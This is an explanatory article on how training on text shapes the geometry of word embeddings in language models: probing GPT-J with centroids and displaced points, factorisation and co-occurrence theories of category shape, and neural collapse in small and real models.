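None of these experiments tested a ball fitted to a category such as birds. GPT-J's results suggest that the centre of such a ball would represent the meaning "bird" poorly, and that the model might define it generically, as a member of a group. For the 50 hypothetical birds with a cosine similarity of 0.2, the centre was only 0.46 units from the overall centroid, and GPT-J's definitions of single words had usually become generic by that distance.

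Most other points in the ball could have the same problem. A random point near its surface would have the same 0.46 units in the birds' shared direction, plus about 0.9 units in a random direction with no particular meaning. But an average of 50 birds may be a clearer signal than a weakened version of one word, so the prediction needs testing.

A better experiment would test the centre both at its original position and after moving it out to 1 unit from the overall centroid, where the tokens are. It would also test points between pairs of birds, random points in the ball, and equivalent points for 50 unrelated words. If only the moved centre worked, this would suggest that "bird" is a direction or a cone. If the original centre and the random points also worked, that would be much stronger evidence for a ball whose interior has meaning.

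The questions need to vary as well, because the wording affects the answers. When mwatkins changed the prompt to "According to the dictionary, '…' means", the model defined about 90% of the points 0.1 units from the centroid as "to be" or "to become" instead of as group members. Counting keywords is also crude, since a correct definition may not contain the expected word. Recording only the most likely answer can hide a gradual change. Recording the probability of "yes" when asking whether the point is an animal, whether it can fly and whether it is a tool would be more informative.

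The experiment should also use several recent models. The follow-up on sixteen models tested random points, centroids and empty strings, but it didn't repeat the displacements of the ten words. The distances at which a word loses its meaning have therefore been measured only in GPT-J.

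## Why training on text puts related words together

Training adjusts a language model's numbers only so that it predicts the next token better. Related words such as "robin" and "sparrow" end up near each other because they occur in similar contexts, even though the training text doesn't label them as birds. Recent theoretical work predicts what shapes the resulting groups should have.

### Similar contexts pull vectors together

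"Robin" and "sparrow" both follow texts such as "In the garden we heard a", so training moves their unembedding vectors towards many of the same hidden states. The same happens to opposites such as "hot" and "cold".

Token embeddings depend more on what comes after a word. Training changes the embedding of "robin" to reduce the model's errors on the tokens that follow it. If similar tokens follow "sparrow", its embedding changes in a similar way. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) shows that, in an idealised model, the distance between two token embeddings grows with the difference between the sets of contexts in which the model predicts them.

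Two words can be more similar in one kind of vector than in the other. "A" and "an" come after much the same words but before different ones, so we would expect their unembedding vectors to be more alike than their token embeddings.

In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) studied how token embeddings develop when their starting values are very small. The embeddings first reflected which next tokens are likely when a text contains a given word, and only later how this depends on the other words in the text. In a model trained on addition, the numbers first formed an ordered line and later also separated into odd and even. When the researchers calculated the next-token statistics for real text, the statistics alone grouped related nouns and arranged the weekdays in a cycle.

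### Four words and four contexts

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, describe training as the factorisation of a large table of words and contexts. A small invented version uses sentences that begin "The organism that … is the". An entry is 1 if the word ever completes the sentence in the training text, and 0 if it never does:

| Word | can move | hunts | uses sunlight for food | lives in water |
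|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| trout | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| oak | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| lotus | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

We first centre the table by subtracting each column's mean. Every mean here is 0.5, so each 1 becomes 0.5 and each 0 becomes −0.5.

The second step is a singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into simple patterns and gives each one a strength, called its singular value. This table has two patterns. One separates animals from plants, and it has a strength of √3, or about 1.73, because it appears in the first three contexts. The other separates water from land, and it has a strength of 1 because it appears only in the last context.

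Each word has a value of 0.5 or −0.5 in each pattern. Multiplying these values by the square root of the pattern's strength gives the word vectors:

| Word | Animal (+) or plant (−) | Water (+) or land (−) |
|---|---|---|
| robin | 0.66 | −0.50 |
| trout | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| oak | −0.66 | −0.50 |
| lotus | −0.66 | 0.50 |

The animals and plants are now on opposite sides. "Robin" is 1 unit from "trout" and 1.32 units from "oak". Each context also has a vector, such as (0.76, 0) for "can move". The dot product of "robin" and "can move" is 0.66 × 0.76 = 0.5, which is their entry in the centred table.

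The square root matters because other word vectors could produce the same scores. If all of the strength went to the context vectors, the words would lie at the corners of a square, and "robin" would be as far from "trout" as from "oak". Zhao and Thrampoulidis's theory avoids this ambiguity by penalising long word vectors and long context vectors equally, which divides the strength evenly between them.

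The table omits how often a word follows a context because the theory describes a model after very long training. As training continues, the gap in score between words that can follow a context and words that can't grows without limit, while the score differences among the possible words stay finite.

### Which distinctions a model learns first

Stronger patterns emerge earlier. Zhao and Thrampoulidis give a formula for the fraction of a pattern that a simplified model has learned by time t:

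a(t) = 1 / (1 + (σe^(2δ) − 1) × e^(−2σt))

Here σ is the pattern's strength, and a larger δ means smaller starting vectors. With δ = 8, which they used in one simulation, the model in the four-word example has learned half of the animal–plant pattern by t = 4.8, but less than 0.2% of the water–land pattern. It reaches half of the water–land pattern at t = 8. The distinctions therefore appear one after another, even though training works on all of them from the start.

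The researchers saw a similar order in a small two-layer language model. It had learned broad classes, such as animals and plants, after 20 passes through the data. Narrower classes, such as organisms that live in water, appeared between passes 40 and 200.

A pattern can also be strong simply because its words are common. Suppose that every context has one correct next word and that half of the words appear in ten times as many contexts as the others. Zhao and Thrampoulidis calculate that distinctions among the common words would be √10, or about 3.2, times as strong as distinctions among the rare words. The common words would separate first and spread more widely, whatever they meant.

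### Categories as combinations of patterns

In real text, a single pattern often has no obvious meaning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis found clearer groups by collecting words that share the same plus or minus sign on each of several patterns. In the four-word example, plus on the first pattern means an animal, and plus on both means a water animal. With 1,000-word vocabularies from children's stories and Wikipedia, combinations of five to seven patterns produced groups such as past-tense verbs, months and numbers. GPT-2's unembedding vectors also contained recognisable groups, although the researchers judged them by reading the words rather than by computing a score.

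Such a category is a convex wedge with flat walls and no outer edge, not a ball. Fixing the signs of two coordinates selects a quarter of the plane, and fixing more signs selects a similar wedge in more dimensions. Zhao and Thrampoulidis define a word's typicality as the sum of the sizes of its values in the chosen patterns, so the most typical members are farthest out rather than nearest a centre. They didn't compare this measure with people's ratings of typicality.

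### Nested categories from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain nested categories by how often words appear near each other. Their measure compares Pᵢⱼ, the probability that words i and j occur together, with PᵢPⱼ, the value expected by chance:

M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

A pair that occurs together three times as often as chance scores 1, and a pair at chance level scores 0. In Wikipedia, the average score fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in the WordNet hierarchy. If word vectors reproduce these scores as dot products, the fitted curve also gives their cosine similarities:

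| Steps | Example | Average M on the fitted curve | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird, bird | 1.97 | 1 |
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.17 | 0.085 |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.048 | 0.025 |
| 4 | bird, tree | 0.014 | 0.007 |

Nava and Wyart prove that, in a regular tree, this kind of decay gives broad divisions more variance than narrow ones. For the seven words "organism", "plant", "animal", "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", the fitted curve gives a strength of 2.7 to the direction that separates plants from animals, and 1.8 to each of the directions that separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. The words therefore form groups within groups, with the widest gaps between the broadest groups.

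The researchers tested this on 15-word trees sampled from WordNet, using up to 5,000 trees for each of 21 starting words. They compared the main directions of the real vectors with the predicted directions. Both the vectors built from Wikipedia counts and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors matched the predictions much better than shuffled vectors did. The match was far weaker for hidden states from the middle layers of Gemma and Llama 3.2 1B, though still better than chance.

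Vectors built only from the fitted curve also reproduced the near-right angles between levels of a hierarchy that Park and colleagues had found in Gemma. A model can therefore have this geometry without any special mechanism for representing hierarchies.

The curve also suggests that a category's name should lie closer to the category's centre than its members do, which would make the name, rather than a typical member such as "robin", the nearest thing to a prototype. Suppose there are 50 kinds of bird, each one step from "bird" and two steps from the others, and all the vectors have a length of 1. The word "bird" would be 0.72 from the centroid of the 50 kinds, while each kind would be 0.95 from it. Real pairs of words vary widely around the curve, so this is only a prediction about averages.

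### When a cluster should be round

Whether a category is round depends on how its members relate to each other. If every pair of birds shares contexts to the same degree, all pairs have the same cosine similarity. Fifty such birds form a regular simplex, which is as round as 50 points can be because the variance is equal in all 49 directions in which they differ.

Now suppose that 25 are garden birds and 25 are seabirds, with a cosine similarity of 0.2 within each group and 0.1 between the groups. The birds then have about four times as much variance along the line between the groups as in any other direction, so the cluster is about twice as wide along that line. With 250 birds in each group, it would be nearly six times as wide.

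A ball could still enclose the stretched category. If each group has 25 birds, all 50 are 0.91 from their shared centroid. An unseen bird from either group would be 0.93 away, and an unrelated word would be 1.08 away.

Training on text should arrange some categories in a circle rather than a cluster. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. They prove that this symmetry arranges the months in a circle in simple word-embedding models, and their predictions also fit large language models. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, provided the vectors had enough dimensions. They attribute this to an underlying variable that affects many words at once, such as the time of year.

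These results give different expectations for different categories:

| How the members share contexts | Expected shape |
|---|---|
| Every pair to the same degree | Round cluster |
| More within subgroups than between them | Stretched cluster with smaller clusters inside |
| According to two independent attributes | Grid, wider along the stronger attribute |
| According to their distance in an order or cycle | Curve or ring |

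A narrow category with no important subgroups should therefore be the most likely to form a round cluster, while a broad category such as animals should contain several levels of clusters. Even for a narrow category, roundness alone wouldn't show that the members belong together, since unrelated words also form a nearly regular simplex.

### Structure that appears early and fades

Longer training can remove some of this structure. Researchers have observed this in image classifiers trained for a very long time, where it is called neural collapse. All the pictures of one class end up at nearly the same point, and the points for different classes are equally far apart, so cats are no closer to dogs than to trucks.

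The same could happen in language models. A long text rarely occurs twice, so most contexts have only one recorded next token, and two contexts seldom share a next token that would show they are related. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) tested this in three small artificial languages in *Structure Before Collapse*.

In the simplest experiment, each of 800 inputs combined an identification number, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of one of four shapes. The model had to produce one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Nothing in the labels indicated that "red circle" and "red square" were related. Yet early in training, the similarity between the model's final hidden states for two inputs closely followed the number of attributes the inputs shared. After thousands of passes through the data, this structure faded, and the hidden states for different labels moved towards being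 equally far apart.

If the collapse were complete, any two labels would have a cosine similarity of −1/7. Each label would occupy a single point, a ball with a radius of zero. But "red" would have no region of its own, because a red circle would be as far from a red square as from a blue star.

The second language had a simple sentence structure, and some of its categories were much more common than others. In the third, a tree structure determined which earlier word controlled the category of the answer. Training followed the same general course in both, but in the third language, models with few dimensions kept much of the early structure until the end of training. In the first two languages, larger models showed the early structure most clearly, so a shortage of dimensions can't be its main cause.

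Zhao and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in a much simpler model that adds word vectors and rescales the sum to length 1. Without the rescaling, the structure of the inputs remained at the end of training.

### How much structure real models keep

Real language models don't seem to collapse completely. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) measured hidden states near the end of 14 GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. It grouped the states by the token that came next, then sorted those tokens into ten categories with k-means. In all but one model, differences between categories accounted for 4% to 12% of the variance. Differences between contexts with the same next token accounted for 79% to 91%.

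In the Pythia models, the categories' share reached 15% to 21% within the first thousand training steps and fell to between 5% and 7% by the middle of training. It then grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six models. OLMo-2 reached its low point after about the same number of training tokens. The early peak and decline resemble those in the artificial languages, but the partial recovery does not. The ten categories were also broad and overlapped only partly with parts of speech, so we can't infer from these figures what happened to a category as narrow as birds.

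Abrahao argues that a category can't shrink to a point as long as context affects which member comes next. "The tiny bird in the hedge was a" makes "wren" likely, while "The bird that caught the rabbit was a" makes "hawk" likely. The odds of "wren" against "hawk" can differ between the two texts only if they lead to different hidden states. Abrahao proves a minimum spread when there are two categories.

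A category's radius at the output may reflect how much the choice between its members depends on context, rather than how vague the concept is. For each token in a category, Abrahao averaged the hidden states that preceded it, then measured how far apart the category's averages were. They were more spread out in categories where context gave more information about which token would come next, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.85 when there were enough categories to compare.

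### Where the theory stops

The factorisation theory assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens, but real models such as GPT-J have far fewer. Zhao and Thrampoulidis suspect that such a model keeps the strongest patterns and drops the rest, and a small simulation with three dimensions supports this. If they are right, the model would lose many of the weak individual differences that make a cluster round but keep the stronger divisions between subgroups.

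The theory also assumes that each context vector can change independently of the others. In a real model, the same layers produce all the hidden states, so changing one usually changes others. The formula for the order of learning uses a simpler measure of error than language models do, but experiments with the usual measure produced the same order.

Training on the artificial languages also repeated the same examples up to 10,000 times, whereas a language model typically trains on most of its text only once or a few times, so it may never reach the stage at which the structure fades. Ordinary text also contains many short contexts that do recur with different next words, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how much these contexts help to preserve meaning.

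Nava and Wyart left out words that could stand for more than one of their concepts, so their theory doesn't explain how a model's layers separate "crane" the bird from "crane" the machine. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) points out that theories based on co-occurrence describe a fixed arrangement of vectors, usually in simplified models, rather than how each layer of a real model transforms that arrangement.
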